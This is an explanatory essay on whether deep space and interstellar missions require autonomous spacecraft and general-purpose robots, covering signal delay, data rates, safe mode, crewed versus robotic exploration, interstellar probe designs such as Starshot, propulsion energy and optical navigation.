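# Robots and AI in deep space travel: whether it depends on them, and what an autonomous spacecraft needs

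## Distance, signal delay and what a spacecraft must decide alone

Deep space is the region beyond the Moon's orbit. People have travelled as far as the Moon, but every craft sent to another planet, to an asteroid or out past the planets has flown without a crew, and engineers on Earth have controlled it by radio. Radio control works less well the farther a craft goes, because signals take longer to arrive and are fainter when they do. This has led to the claim that travel through deep space, and certainly to other stars, must wait for robots and artificial intelligence (AI) that can run a mission without help. The strong form of the claim is that such missions need general-purpose robots, which can do many physical tasks, including ones their designers did not foresee. A weaker form is that they need only software that can steer, plan and recover from faults.

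### Signal delay

Radio and laser signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and nothing travels faster. The signal delay is the time a signal takes to go one way between Earth and a spacecraft. Each astronomical unit (AU) of distance, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, adds 8.3 minutes to the delay. People on Earth learn of an event at the spacecraft at least one signal delay after it happens, and their response can't reach the spacecraft in less than the round-trip time, which is twice the delay.

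The delays below for the Moon, Mars, Neptune and Proxima Centauri (the nearest star to the Sun) come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. Jupiter's delays are calculated from its distance from Earth, which varies between 588 and 968 million kilometres. Saturn's longer delay comes from a worksheet by Radio JOVE (2001), a NASA education project, and its shorter delay is calculated from the worksheet's average orbits.

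| Place | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 1 h 5 min to 1 h 48 min |
| Saturn | 71 to 88 minutes | 2 h 22 min to 2 h 56 min |
| Neptune, average | 4 h 10 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 years | 8.48 years |

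A person on Earth can drive a vehicle on the Moon by remote control despite the signal delay, as Soviet crews did with the Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. Mars is too far away for this. A driver who saw a rock ahead would be looking at a scene between 3 and 22 minutes old, and the command to brake would take equally long to arrive.

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant machine people have built. It passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, a distance of 173 AU according to EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026). Because of a fault, the craft had been sending only its carrier, the radio wave on which data normally travel, since 14 November. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said at an event described in Foust's *Light-day journey* (2026). NASA still had no data from the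 craft on 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). At this distance, those thirteen days leave room for only six exchanges if each command has to wait for the result of the one before.

### Faint signals, shared antennas and blackouts

A transmitter's beam widens as it travels, so the power that a dish on Earth collects falls with the square of the distance. A receiver needs a certain amount of energy to tell each bit from the noise. With the same transmitter and the same dishes, then, the data rate falls in the same proportion:

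data rate ∝ 1 / distance²

Neptune is 30 AU from the Sun and Jupiter 5.2, so a given radio's data rate is about 33 times lower from Neptune than from Jupiter. The rate drops by another factor of 33 at Voyager 1's current distance. A radio that sends 33,000 bits a second from Jupiter would take five minutes to return a picture of ten million bits. The same picture would take 2 hours 47 minutes from Neptune and nearly four days from where Voyager 1 is now. From Proxima Centauri, the radio would deliver one bit every 22 hours, so an interstellar probe would need an enormously stronger transmitter, far larger receivers, or both.

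Engineers can make up for some of this with bigger antennas, more power and better compression, but the link tends to be worst when they most need it. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap from a workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) point out that the data rate drops sharply when something goes wrong on board, as it did on the Jupiter orbiter Galileo and the test craft Deep Space 1. A craft that cannot point its main dish accurately has to use a smaller antenna, and a person on Earth must then diagnose the problem from very little data.

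Antenna time is also scarce, because many missions share the Deep Space Network, which NASA uses to communicate with its distant craft. The network has three groups of large dishes, in California, Spain and Australia, placed so that one group or another faces most of the sky as the Earth turns. A craft can report a problem only when a dish is available to receive its signal. If a mission has only a few booked hours a day, waiting for a dish may add most of a day to the delays in the table.

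Spacecraft also face communication blackouts. An orbiter loses contact whenever it passes behind its planet. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and NASA stops sending commands there for roughly two weeks because hot gas around the Sun can garble them, and a garbled command may be worse than none. Jupiter passes behind the Sun about every 13 months. Signal delays are also near their longest during these periods, because the planet is near its farthest from Earth.

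### A flyby at Neptune

Triton, Neptune's largest moon, has geysers. Suppose a probe flies past it at 17 kilometres a second, about Voyager 1's present speed, and photographs a new plume. The picture takes nearly 4.2 hours to reach Earth. Even if someone there immediately decides to target the plume, the command takes just as long to get back. By the time it arrives, 8.3 hours after the picture was sent, the probe has moved about 500,000 kilometres, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

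The camera would therefore have to spot the plume from more than 500,000 kilometres away for controllers on Earth to have any say. At that distance Triton, which is 2,700 kilometres wide, would look smaller than the full Moon does from Earth. Adding the 2 hours 47 minutes needed to send the picture in the example above, plus two hours for a very quick meeting, raises the distance to more than 800,000 kilometres. Ono and colleagues argue that by the time the view is sharp enough to aim with, too little time remains for controllers to send a solution. The craft itself would have to confirm the plume with a second look, compute a new path, check that it has the fuel and that the burn breaks no safety rule, and fire the engine.

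The case for onboard decisions is strong for a single fast pass, because only the craft can respond in time to a plume that appears in the last eight hours. It is weaker for a craft that stays. The mission that Ono and colleagues propose would orbit Neptune and pass Triton many times, and they think a plume might last for months, in which case people could aim a later pass. They accept that such a mission could in theory do without onboard adaptation, but with fewer flights through plumes, less accurate drops of its smaller probes and much less data. Discovery also does not always need a quick reaction. Voyager 2 photographed Triton's geysers in 1989 while running a sequence that people had written beforehand.

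Distance also slows learning from one mission to the next. A trip to Mars takes six to eight months and a launch window opens every 26 months, so NASA could learn from each of 22 missions before designing the next. Reaching Saturn's moons takes about ten years, and a probe that meets something unexpected at Neptune cannot count on a successor within decades. This is the more basic reason Ono and colleagues want a single spacecraft to do the adapting that used to happen between missions.

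### Automation and autonomy

Automation means running a fixed sequence, whereas autonomy means choosing actions based on what the craft senses at the time. A camera that takes forty pictures at set times is automated, however complex the schedule. A camera system that detects a plume in the third picture and uses the other thirty-seven to photograph it has some autonomy. The distinction is a little fuzzy, since a simple trigger ("when the light sensor fires, start the camera") responds to the surroundings but involves no choice.

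Supervised autonomy gives a spacecraft more freedom than fixed sequences and triggers do. People set the goals and limits, onboard software chooses the steps, and people review the results at the next contact and can change the goals. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars works this way for part of its day. It has steered itself for about 90 per cent of the distance it has covered, and an onboard planner can rearrange its activities. But it moves its arm only after engineers on Earth have checked the motion for collisions. Because one machine can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks, calling a spacecraft "autonomous" means little without specifying the tasks.

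The most autonomous spacecraft would set its own aims, deciding which questions to investigate. No spacecraft does this yet, but a probe visiting another planetary system might need to, because a signal would take years to reach Earth and return. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would cover the distance from the Sun to Neptune in under two days, so Earth could not revise even its broadest goal during the visit. People could still write the aims in advance as a conditional plan, with different instructions depending on whether a planet has an atmosphere, for example. Ono and colleagues recommend such plans but doubt that anyone can list all the cases for a world nobody has seen. Whether to write a longer list or build a machine that forms its own hypotheses is still disputed, and no mission flown so far has settled it.

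### From hardwired probes to adaptive ones

Ono and colleagues describe three stages in the history of spacecraft, which became less independent in the second and more independent again in the third.

The earliest probes ran entirely by themselves because they had to. Pioneer 4, which the United States launched towards the Moon in 1959, used a hydraulic timer to release the mechanism that slowed its spin, and a light sensor that moonlight would trigger. It carried no radio receiver, so people on the ground could listen to it but not send it commands. Ono and colleagues call such craft fully autonomous in execution but not adaptive. Under the distinction above, they were automated.

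Digital computers and command receivers then made spacecraft far more flexible but less independent. Engineers could now change the plan after launch, so the work of interpreting data, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do moved to the ground. When Galileo's main antenna failed to open, engineers sent up new software to compress its data. On Deep Space 1, they turned a science camera into a star tracker, the instrument a craft uses to tell which way it is facing. Voyager's in-flight repairs also depended on people on the ground. Each fix was therefore limited by the signal delay, the data rate and the number of skilled people available.

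The third stage, in which the craft does its own adapting, is mostly a proposal from researchers who want agencies to fund it. Parts of it have flown: Deep Impact used its own camera images to steer into a comet in 2005, and DART hit an asteroid by similar means in 2022. But those craft only chose how to reach a target that people had picked. The roadmap proposes a machine that can also notice that the target was the wrong one, or find a new use for a damaged sensor, and describes this as still to be built.

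### When waiting for Earth works

Wang (2025) argues in *Space AI*, a survey of the field, that delay, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions make both manual control and rigid programming inadequate for many future missions. That is true during certain hours of a mission. For most of the rest, engineers have the craft stop and wait for instructions, a simple approach that has worked very well.

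Safe mode is a protective state in which a spacecraft stops non-essential work, maintains power and contact, and waits for instructions from Earth. When a reading goes out of bounds, the software typically switches off the instruments, turns the solar panels to the Sun and an antenna to the Earth, and switches to a slow but reliable radio link. The software only has to reach a condition in which nothing gets worse for a few days, which it can do without identifying the fault.

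During cruise, the long coast between planets, that is usually easy because the craft follows its path whether its computer works or not. As Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) notes, Voyager 1 cannot change its speed, so the fault did not affect when it crossed the light-day mark. A parked rover can wait as well. When the Mars rover Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005, engineers took 39 Martian days to work out and command its escape, and the rover lost only time.

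While a spacecraft waits for instructions, it must stay warm and powered and, above all, keep its antenna pointed at Earth. For Voyager, that requires working thrusters and propellant that has not frozen. If the antenna loses its aim, instructions may never reach the craft.

Some phases of a mission are too short for a spacecraft to wait for instructions from Earth. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. When the one-way signal delay is longer than that, the craft has landed or crashed before controllers learn that its descent has begun.

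Orbit insertion, the engine burn that slows a craft enough for a planet to capture it, is almost as strict, because the burn has to happen near the closest approach. Japan's Akatsuki probe lost its main engine partway through the burn at Venus in 2010 and flew past the planet. Its path around the Sun happened to bring it back for a second, successful try five years later. For such phases, engineers usually change the ordinary rule so that the craft responds to a fault by switching to a backup and carrying on. The whole sequence has to work the first time it runs, and Ono and colleagues put planetary flybys in the same class.

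A short-lived lander can stop working before Earth has time to respond to its data. The European probe Huygens, which landed on Saturn's moon Titan in 2005, returned data from the surface through its companion craft Cassini for little more than an hour. A radio signal takes more than two hours to travel to Saturn and back, so controllers could not have responded to anything Huygens sent from the surface before the relay ended.

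## The argument that deep space travel needs capable robots

The argument for capable robots starts from the signal delay, but the delay is only one part of it. Advocates seldom set the whole thing out. As a series of steps, it runs:

1. Earth cannot steer the mission in time.
2. The destination will hold things that nobody planned for.
3. Equipment breaks on long missions, and some repairs need hands.
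4. People cannot go along to do this work, or cannot do it alone.
5. The mission therefore needs machines that can handle unforeseen tasks.

The conclusion follows only for a mission where all four premises hold and which would fail if the unforeseen tasks weren't done. For example, a probe flying past Neptune may miss a new plume because Earth can't respond in time, but it can still send back good pictures of everything else.

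A mission can also need clever software without needing a robot with arms. Software that plans observations or diagnoses a fault adds little to a spacecraft's mass, whereas a robot that can open a panel and replace a pump needs joints, tools, spare parts and power.

### Whether Earth can steer in time

Signal delay alone does not rule out control from Earth. Stahl (2025) points out in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active space mission still relies on people. That includes Voyager 1, even though a signal takes two days to get there and back. Within the solar system, the first premise holds only for short phases, such as a landing, that cannot wait for instructions from Earth.

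Very few decisions at another star can wait for instructions from Earth. Aerospace America's *Exploring Other Worlds Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a talk in which Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory discussed a probe to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. The trip would probably take much more than 70 years, and the probe would have to do its science without people. This is clearly true of a probe that flies straight through the system. A probe that stopped there and lasted 40 years could complete four or five exchanges with Earth, so people could still revise its goals but not direct its daily work.

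### What surprises have demanded so far

Few people dispute that new places hold surprises. Ono and colleagues' examples include active volcanoes on Jupiter's moon Io and signs of continuing geological activity on Pluto. They also cite missions that were unprepared for what they found, and those missions ended very differently.

OSIRIS-REx, a NASA craft that collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu, found a much rockier surface than its designers had expected. They had planned to guide the touchdown by laser ranging, but judged that too risky and switched to an experimental method that used camera images. People on Earth had nearly two years to do this work while the craft stayed near the asteroid. When the Perseverance rover drilled its first rock on Mars, the core crumbled to powder. The team drove the rover to another rock and collected a core the next month.

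The InSight lander carried a probe that was meant to hammer itself into the Martian ground, but the soil did not grip it. The team tried for nearly two years to get it moving, partly by pushing on it with the lander's arm, and then gave up. At Saturn, Cassini discovered a plume of water from the moon Enceladus and flew through it several times, but its instruments could identify only fairly light molecules. When the mission was designed, nobody knew that Enceladus might be a place to look for life.

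Of these missions, InSight best supports the case for a more dexterous machine, because a person with a shovel might well have buried the mole. The Bennu mission needed new software and time, while Cassini needed a different instrument, which a robot could have supplied only if it had a well-equipped workshop.

### Whether adaptive spacecraft are a prerequisite

Ono and colleagues go further and call adaptive spacecraft a prerequisite for exploring the systems of Uranus and Neptune, the Kuiper belt (a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune), the far more distant Oort cloud of comets, and planets around other stars.

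Ono and colleagues propose a single craft that would survey a world, land on it and then drill, because learning from one mission to the next is slow. At Mars, NASA went from a flyby in the 1960s to an orbiter in 1971, stationary landers in 1976, a small rover in 1997 and then the large rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. The same five steps at Saturn would take a century if each trip took ten years and building the next craft after the results came in took ten more. On that schedule, all 22 of NASA's Mars missions, flown one after another, would take 440 years. Ono and colleagues compare today's spacecraft to pandas, which depend on a narrow diet, and the craft they want to rats, which can live almost anywhere.

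Deep space exploration does not always require a spacecraft that can make its own plans. NASA's Voyager 2 visited Neptune, and its New Horizons probe flew past Pluto in 2015 and past Arrokoth, a small body in the Kuiper belt, in 2019. Neither craft could form a new plan by itself. That ability is closer to a prerequisite for drilling into a world that nobody has surveyed, or for searching an ocean under its ice.

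Long cruises are a stronger reason for adaptable hardware than for onboard intelligence. Once a flexible craft is orbiting Saturn, people can study its first pictures for a year and send it a new plan, much as the OSIRIS-REx team did at Bennu. Ono and colleagues count that mission as an early example of the one-mission approach, along with the Viking missions, which combined orbiters with landers. Their separate argument for onboard intelligence is that a highly flexible craft could take up too many configurations for a ground team to manage over a slow, intermittent link. That is plausible, but nobody has yet flown a craft flexible enough to test it.

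The proposed machine need not resemble a person. Suggested designs include extra joints, modules that rearrange themselves, and groups of small robots that change formation. Such a system would handle a wider range of tasks than a Mars rover, but a much narrower range than a human technician.

### Long missions and physical repair

Voyager 1 has run for 49 years without physical repair because engineers could change its software and switch to backup parts. New Horizons took nine and a half years to reach Pluto and needed no physical repair either. These flights show that not every long mission needs a repair robot. They are weaker evidence that the next long mission can do without one, because the Voyagers are among the craft that survived, and an average craft would probably not last as long.

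Software cannot free a jammed mechanism. Galileo's main antenna stayed partly closed for the whole mission, and engineers made up for only part of the loss by compressing the spacecraft's data. Space shuttle crews were able to visit the Hubble Space Telescope five times to repair and upgrade it because it orbits close to Earth. The ability to make physical repairs is therefore useful in space, but a mission without it often returns less data instead of failing outright.

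The case for repair is stronger when a journey lasts 50 to 100 years and the hardest work comes at the end. *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions*, a set of slides by Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, discusses large, costly starships. Ellery thinks relying on a storeroom of ready-made modules is unrealistic. He wants an onboard workshop that could make any component from about ten basic materials, and notes that it would need considerable intelligence to plan and schedule its own work.

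### Sending people instead

A trained person can already do most of the tasks people want general-purpose robots to do. The dispute over whether to send a person mostly concerns the Moon and Mars, since no space agency has a programme to send a crew any farther.

*Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency* (Crawford, 2012) argues that astronauts work so much faster than rovers that crewed missions can justify their cost. The Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 kilometres of the Moon in three days. The rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4 kilometres of Mars. Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, wrote that a human explorer could do in less than a minute most of what a rover can do in a perfect Martian day. A Martian day lasts about 1,480 minutes, so Crawford takes this to mean that a human is roughly 1,500 times as fast.

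A field test at Haughton crater in the Canadian Arctic gave a smaller ratio. Researchers compared a person in a spacesuit with a rover that operators in California drove remotely, and concluded that people could be 10 to 100 times more productive per hour than future rovers controlled from Earth. Crawford thinks the gap on Mars would be wider, because the operators in California could respond in real time, unlike those driving a Mars rover from Earth.

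He also counted scientific papers. The Apollo crews spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, and their missions have led to more than a thousand times as many papers per day of fieldwork as Spirit and Opportunity.

These ratios have several causes. Opportunity had little solar power and usually got new instructions once a day, so its slow progress is a poor guide to what a rover with more power and better software could do. Perseverance now steers itself for most of its driving. The count of papers depends heavily on the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that the astronauts brought home, which laboratories can study for decades. Robots can bring back rock too, but they had returned only 0.32 kilograms from the Moon when Crawford wrote. China's Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 have since added about 3.7 kilograms, which brings the robotic total to about a hundredth of Apollo's.

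Crawford puts the cost of Apollo at about $175 billion in 2011 money. This was 70 times the cost of the mission that took Curiosity to Mars, but only about 12 times as much per landing site. He accepts that crewed missions to Mars would probably cost more than Apollo, but adds that scientists would not have to pay most of the bill, because governments send people into space mainly for political and industrial reasons. He also observes that Mars rovers have become bigger and more expensive, even though computers have shrunk. Better software does not help a tiny rover climb over a rock the size of an orange, so a capable rover needs a large enough body as well as AI.

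Rees and Goldsmith come to the opposite conclusion in *The End of Astronauts*. They argue that robots can outperform astronauts at a far lower cost and without risking anyone's life. According to Penguin Random House, they say that exploration beyond low Earth orbit should go ahead without people. According to the book's description on NetGalley, no robot can match a geologist's expertise today, but much of this advantage will have gone by the time a geologist lands on Mars.

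That forecast depends on when the geologist arrives, and recent news makes it more likely to come true. SpaceX has put off a Mars mission planned for 2026 so that it can concentrate on the Moon, according to AIAA's *SpaceX Puts Mars Plans on Hold to Prioritize NASA Moon Effort* (2026). The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) describes how NASA is also concentrating on a lunar base. Each year of delay gives engineers more time to improve the robots that a Mars crew would have to outperform.

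Human bodies will not improve as quickly as robots. *In Person or Proxy to Mars and Beyond?* (Klaes, 2022) cites the radiation on Mars, gravity only 38 per cent as strong as Earth's, and the strain of living underground for years. A crew at Mars would also be months or years from help, while astronauts in low Earth orbit are only hours away. These are reasons to expect few people on Mars for a long time, but they do not show that a crew could never go.

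Other writers want both robots and people. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that one robot may soon match a person's scientific output per hour for much less money, but that people would greatly speed up building industry and outposts in space.

In *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), published on Centauri Dreams, the website he writes, Paul Gilster expects machines to go first to every new place. People may follow with the machines' help, one day even to Proxima Centauri. Gilster is responding to an essay by Robin Wordsworth of Harvard University, who would rather see whole ecosystems spread beyond Earth, at first in enclosed habitats, than either robots alone or people surrounded by machinery. This would be a huge undertaking, since by Wordsworth's figures supporting one person in an industrialised country takes 3 to 10 hectares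 of land, while the whole International Space Station has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747. He also observes that the machines people send into space cannot yet grow, which even the simplest bacterium can do.

### Why a crewed ship also needs autonomy

Crewed missions would need autonomy too. A crew on the space station can talk to a doctor on Earth almost at once. On Mars, the crew could wait 44 minutes for an answer, while a person who has stopped breathing can survive for only a few minutes. When Mars is behind the Sun, the answer might not come at all. The crew would need medical training, as well as software to help diagnose conditions that nobody on board had seen before.

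Life support raises similar problems. A fault in the equipment that removes carbon dioxide or recycles water usually leaves more time to respond than a medical emergency does, but a crew of four or six can't include a specialist in every system or watch all the readings day and night. Controllers on Earth do much of that work for the space station.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes how AI could take over some of this work by analysing the problem, repairing it and then estimating how the fault will affect the rest of the mission. Anderson's doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026), is about building AI into such craft.

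On a crewed ship, the software matters more than the robots because the crew can do the physical work. The exception is equipment sent ahead of the crew. A fuel plant sent to Mars one launch window earlier would have to survive there for well over a year with nobody to unblock a filter or replace a valve.

### Four kinds of interstellar probe

No crew is likely to reach another star for a very long time, if ever, so the debate over interstellar missions is about how capable the machines must be. Hein and Baxter distinguish four types of interstellar probe by the work each would do.

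An Explorer studies a planetary system that telescopes have already observed, following a science plan that people wrote before launch. It has to recognise images and signals, correct its course, cope with faults and set priorities for any smaller probes it releases. It might also make spare parts from stored designs.

A Philosopher writes its own science plan. When it notices something unexpected, it forms a hypothesis and works out how to test it. It must follow rules, such as not contaminating a world that may have life. It can also use some local material, perhaps to build more small probes.

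A Founder changes the place it visits. It must find and process raw materials, then design, build and test large structures, which could include a habitat ready for people. In the most ambitious version, the probe would grow the first colonists from embryos and raise them without human adults.

An Ambassador has a Philosopher's abilities and can also talk to an alien civilisation, whose language it would have to learn. Hein and Baxter think it would need social and ethical judgement as well. They argue that if the aliens had a more advanced AI, the probe could not prove in advance that dealing with that AI was safe.

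To compare the probes, they borrow a measure of intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In simplified form:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

μ is an environment and g is a goal. V is the machine's expected success at achieving that goal in that environment, from 0 to 1. The weights ν and γ reflect how likely each environment and each goal is, and the sum runs over all environments and goals. A machine therefore scores well if it can achieve many likely goals in many likely environments.

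Hein and Baxter assume that an Explorer's V drops almost to zero in any environment that differs enough from the solar system, so its total score does too. This is a belief about pattern-recognition software, which in 2018 often failed on data unlike its training examples, and the formula does not prove it. The assumption explains why they would send an Explorer only to a system that astronomers know well.

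They then ask whether these probes need artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. They think most uses do not, because narrow but very good software could in principle do each job. They think the Founder may need it, because a habitat is so complex that its parts will interact in ways nobody foresaw, and fixing the resulting problems takes improvisation.

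Ellery is stricter. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports on his *Progress in Aerospace Sciences* paper, *The state of hybrid artificial intelligence for interstellar missions*. He thinks existing AI could mostly handle the cruise, but that exploring another planetary system after slowing down would take near-human ability. Unless AI improves, he thinks a mission is unlikely to succeed at anything beyond a rapid flyby, and even then he assumes the spacecraft won't need to repair itself.

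He argues that neural networks learn from large sets of examples, which aren't available in advance for a planetary system that nobody has visited. Programs that follow explicit logical rules are more predictable but fail when a situation gets too complicated. He recommends combining the two approaches. In his slides, he says it is plausible that AI is already good enough for flybys. He also says it is unclear whether a robot could search for life on a planet of another star, because it would have to form and test hypotheses in unknown surroundings.

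Hein and Baxter would treat that kind of science as one more specific skill, whereas Ellery thinks it requires something close to general intelligence. His claim that neural networks cannot learn from single examples is out of date, because large language models, though not his main concern, can often pick up a new task from one or two examples in their instructions. His doubts about self-repair have held up better. Nobody has built a machine that can make and fit all its own parts, even on Earth, where engineers could help it.

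### Starshot and safety in numbers

Breakthrough Starshot was a plan to reach another star without repair robots. Yuri Milner announced it in 2016, and Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the design. A mothership would release a swarm of probes, each about as heavy as a paperclip and attached to a thin sail about four metres wide. Ground-based lasers with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push each sail for about ten minutes, accelerating it to 20 per cent of the speed of light. The probe would pass Proxima Centauri about two decades later.

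A probe this small has no room for spare parts or for arms to install them, so the plan relies on sending many probes. If 99 of every 100 failed on the way, about ten of a thousand would still arrive. Ellery describes the general approach as a scattershot of cheap probes, possibly millions of them, and accepts that it makes sense today.

Sending many probes protects against random damage, such as a collision with dust, but not against a flaw that all the probes share. Zachary Manchester, an engineer who worked on Starshot, had seen this happen with his ChipSats, stamp-sized satellites that became the leading candidate for the probe. He launched about 100 in 2014, but a glitch prevented them from deploying, and they burned up in the atmosphere. In 2019 he released 105 and showed that they could communicate with one another in orbit.

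Starshot's probes would still need some autonomy. At a fifth of the speed of light, a probe covers the distance from Earth to the Sun in 42 minutes. It would have to find the planet, aim its camera and point its transmitter home without help, using a computer that weighs about a gram. It might send back very little data. Mason Peck, an engineer who joined the project early, thinks even one bit would be valuable if it answered a good question, such as whether a planet's air contains a certain amount of oxygen.

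Starshot is on hold. Its executive director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that it was trying to pass parts of the work to others. James Benford, who led its sail team, dates the pause to 2024 in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) and rejects reports that the project was cancelled. He argues that the first phase was only meant to find out whether anything made the idea impossible, and that the team found credible solutions to the major problems. He says these solutions are still only concepts and need experiments. The people who worked on them have since moved to other programmes.

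### Propulsion and energy

Starshot's main obstacles had little to do with robotics. Kelvin Long, another engineer on the project, says lasers cost about $100 per watt, so 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. He thinks the price would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt.

More capable robots make the energy problem worse, because they are heavier. The energy of motion of a craft with mass m and speed v is:

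E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light and γ is the Lorentz factor from relativity, unrelated to the weight in Goertzel's measure. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ − 1 is about 0.005, so each tonne of spacecraft has 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. That is about 126 terawatt-hours, roughly what the world's power stations generate in a day and a half. Project Daedalus, a British starship study from the 1970s that included repair robots, had a payload of 450 tonnes. Bringing that mass to a tenth of the speed of light would take nearly two years of the world's electricity, even if none were wasted. To stop at its destination, the craft would have to shed the same amount of energy.

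Capable robots may be necessary for a mission that stops at another star, but they are far from sufficient. Without a much better engine, they would also have to survive a very long trip. At Voyager 1's present speed, reaching Proxima Centauri would take about 75,000 years.

### Which technology arrives first

If propulsion is the harder problem, capable robots may be ready before a starship is. Wiley (2011) makes an argument of this kind in *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel*. He gives three reasons why one technology tends to arrive after another. It may need the earlier one as a part or a tool, it may need a larger and better organised society to pay for it, or it may be more complicated.

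Wiley doubts that AI is a direct prerequisite for interstellar travel. He still expects human-level AI and the ability to copy a person's mind into a computer to come first, because many people already work on computing and brain research for other reasons, while starship engines have few other uses. He puts the gap at several decades, possibly a century. By the time engineers could launch a mission to another star, they could give it a machine crew that needed no food, air or company, so there would be little reason to send people. He therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on propulsion and navigation instead of life support.

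So far, events have fitted his order. AI has improved enormously since 2011, while Starshot has stopped at the concept stage. But his argument is stronger for software than for hardware. Better AI software does not automatically produce a machine that can maintain itself for a century, and engineers cannot quickly find out whether one will last that long. Ellery's *Will Self-Replication Technology Precede Interstellar Propulsion Technology?* raises the same question about machines that copy themselves, for which the answer is less obvious.

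Wiley's conclusion about people also depends on why anyone would go. Machines can explore for people who stay at home. But if the goal is for people to live around another star, sending machines instead of people does not achieve it unless a copied mind counts as a person. Wiley thinks it does, though he knows that many people disagree.

### What each kind of mission needs

The table applies these arguments to eight kinds of mission. Spacecraft have flown the first four. The entries for the other four are judgements about unbuilt designs. The last column refers only to machines that can do unforeseen physical work.

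| Mission | What the craft must do without Earth | Does it need a general-purpose robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Flyby | Run a stored sequence and protect itself. To catch a brief event, it must also detect it and re-aim. | No. Voyager and New Horizons had none. |
| Orbiter | Complete the braking burn despite faults. Afterwards it can usually wait for instructions. | No, though a repair robot might have freed Galileo's antenna. |
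| Lander or rover | Land, avoid hazards and keep itself warm and powered. | No on well-studied ground. More versatile tools would help on unknown ground, as InSight's mole suggests. |
| Sample return | Control the contact with the surface, collect the sample and leave. | No for sites that people have surveyed. A first visit to a distant world would need a more adaptable sampler. |
| Crewed Mars | Keep life support running and help with medical care and faults while Earth's answer is on its way. | Useful but probably not essential while a crew is there. The need is greater for equipment that arrives before the crew. |
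| Interstellar flyby | Find the planets, aim the instruments and send the results home, after decades in flight. | No if many cheap probes can replace repair. A single large probe might need one. |
| Interstellar rendezvous | Slow down, choose an orbit, plan the research and keep working for decades. | Probably, at least for repairs. Open-ended science also needs AI like that of Hein and Baxter's Philosopher. |
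| Settlement | Find materials, then build, test and maintain a habitat whose failure could kill everyone in it. | Yes if the habitat must be ready before people arrive. Settlers on the spot could do some of the work. |

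## Navigating, driving and landing without help from Earth

A probe closing on an asteroid, a lander under its parachute and a rover among boulders all run the same loop:

1. Sense: take a picture or read an instrument.
2. Estimate: work out position, speed and orientation.
3. Predict: calculate where the craft will go if nothing changes.
4. Choose: pick a manoeuvre that brings the path closer to the planned one.
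5. Act: fire a thruster or turn a wheel.
6. Check: take a new reading and compare it with the prediction.

Estimating is often the hardest step, because no single sensor is good enough. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure turning and acceleration many times a second, but the software has to add up their readings to get a position, so small errors accumulate. A camera or radar gives a fresh fix less often and with errors of its own. The software therefore blends the two. In the simplest case:

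new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P² / (P² + R²)

P is the likely error of the prediction and R is the likely error of the measurement. If the prediction may be 300 kilometres out and the measurement 100 kilometres out, K is 0.9, and the estimate moves nine-tenths of the way to the measurement. Engineers often add a rule that discards any measurement too far from the prediction, assuming the sensor has failed. If they set P too low, the software will give too little weight to a working sensor.

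### Steering by asteroids and stars

People on Earth usually estimate the position and speed of a craft in deep space. They time a radio signal's round trip to get the craft's distance, and measure the shift in the signal's frequency to get its speed towards or away from Earth. This is very precise, but it takes antenna time and gives a position relative to Earth. Near a small asteroid or comet, the position relative to the target matters more, and astronomers may know the target's orbit only to within tens of kilometres. A camera on the craft can measure the direction to the target directly.

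Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in 1998, navigated this way by itself. It photographed asteroids against the background stars. Since the software had a catalogue of the stars, each picture gave the direction to an asteroid whose orbit it also had on file. One direction places the craft somewhere along a line through the asteroid, and a second asteroid gives another line that crosses it. The error grows with distance:

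position error ≈ distance × angular error

If a camera measures directions to five millionths of a radian, about one arcsecond, sighting an asteroid 100 million kilometres away fixes the craft's position to about 500 kilometres. Sighting one 100,000 kilometres away fixes it to half a kilometre. Optical navigation is therefore rather imprecise during a long cruise and very precise on the final approach.

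Autonomous navigation depends on finding the target. When Deep Space 1 flew past the asteroid Braille in 1999, the asteroid was fainter than expected, the software failed to track it, and the camera was pointing the wrong way at closest approach. Two years later, the software kept the nucleus of comet Borrelly in view. In 2005, Deep Impact's impactor used software derived from Deep Space 1's to make three course corrections in the last 90 minutes before it hit a comet, when signals took more than seven minutes to travel between the spacecraft and Earth.

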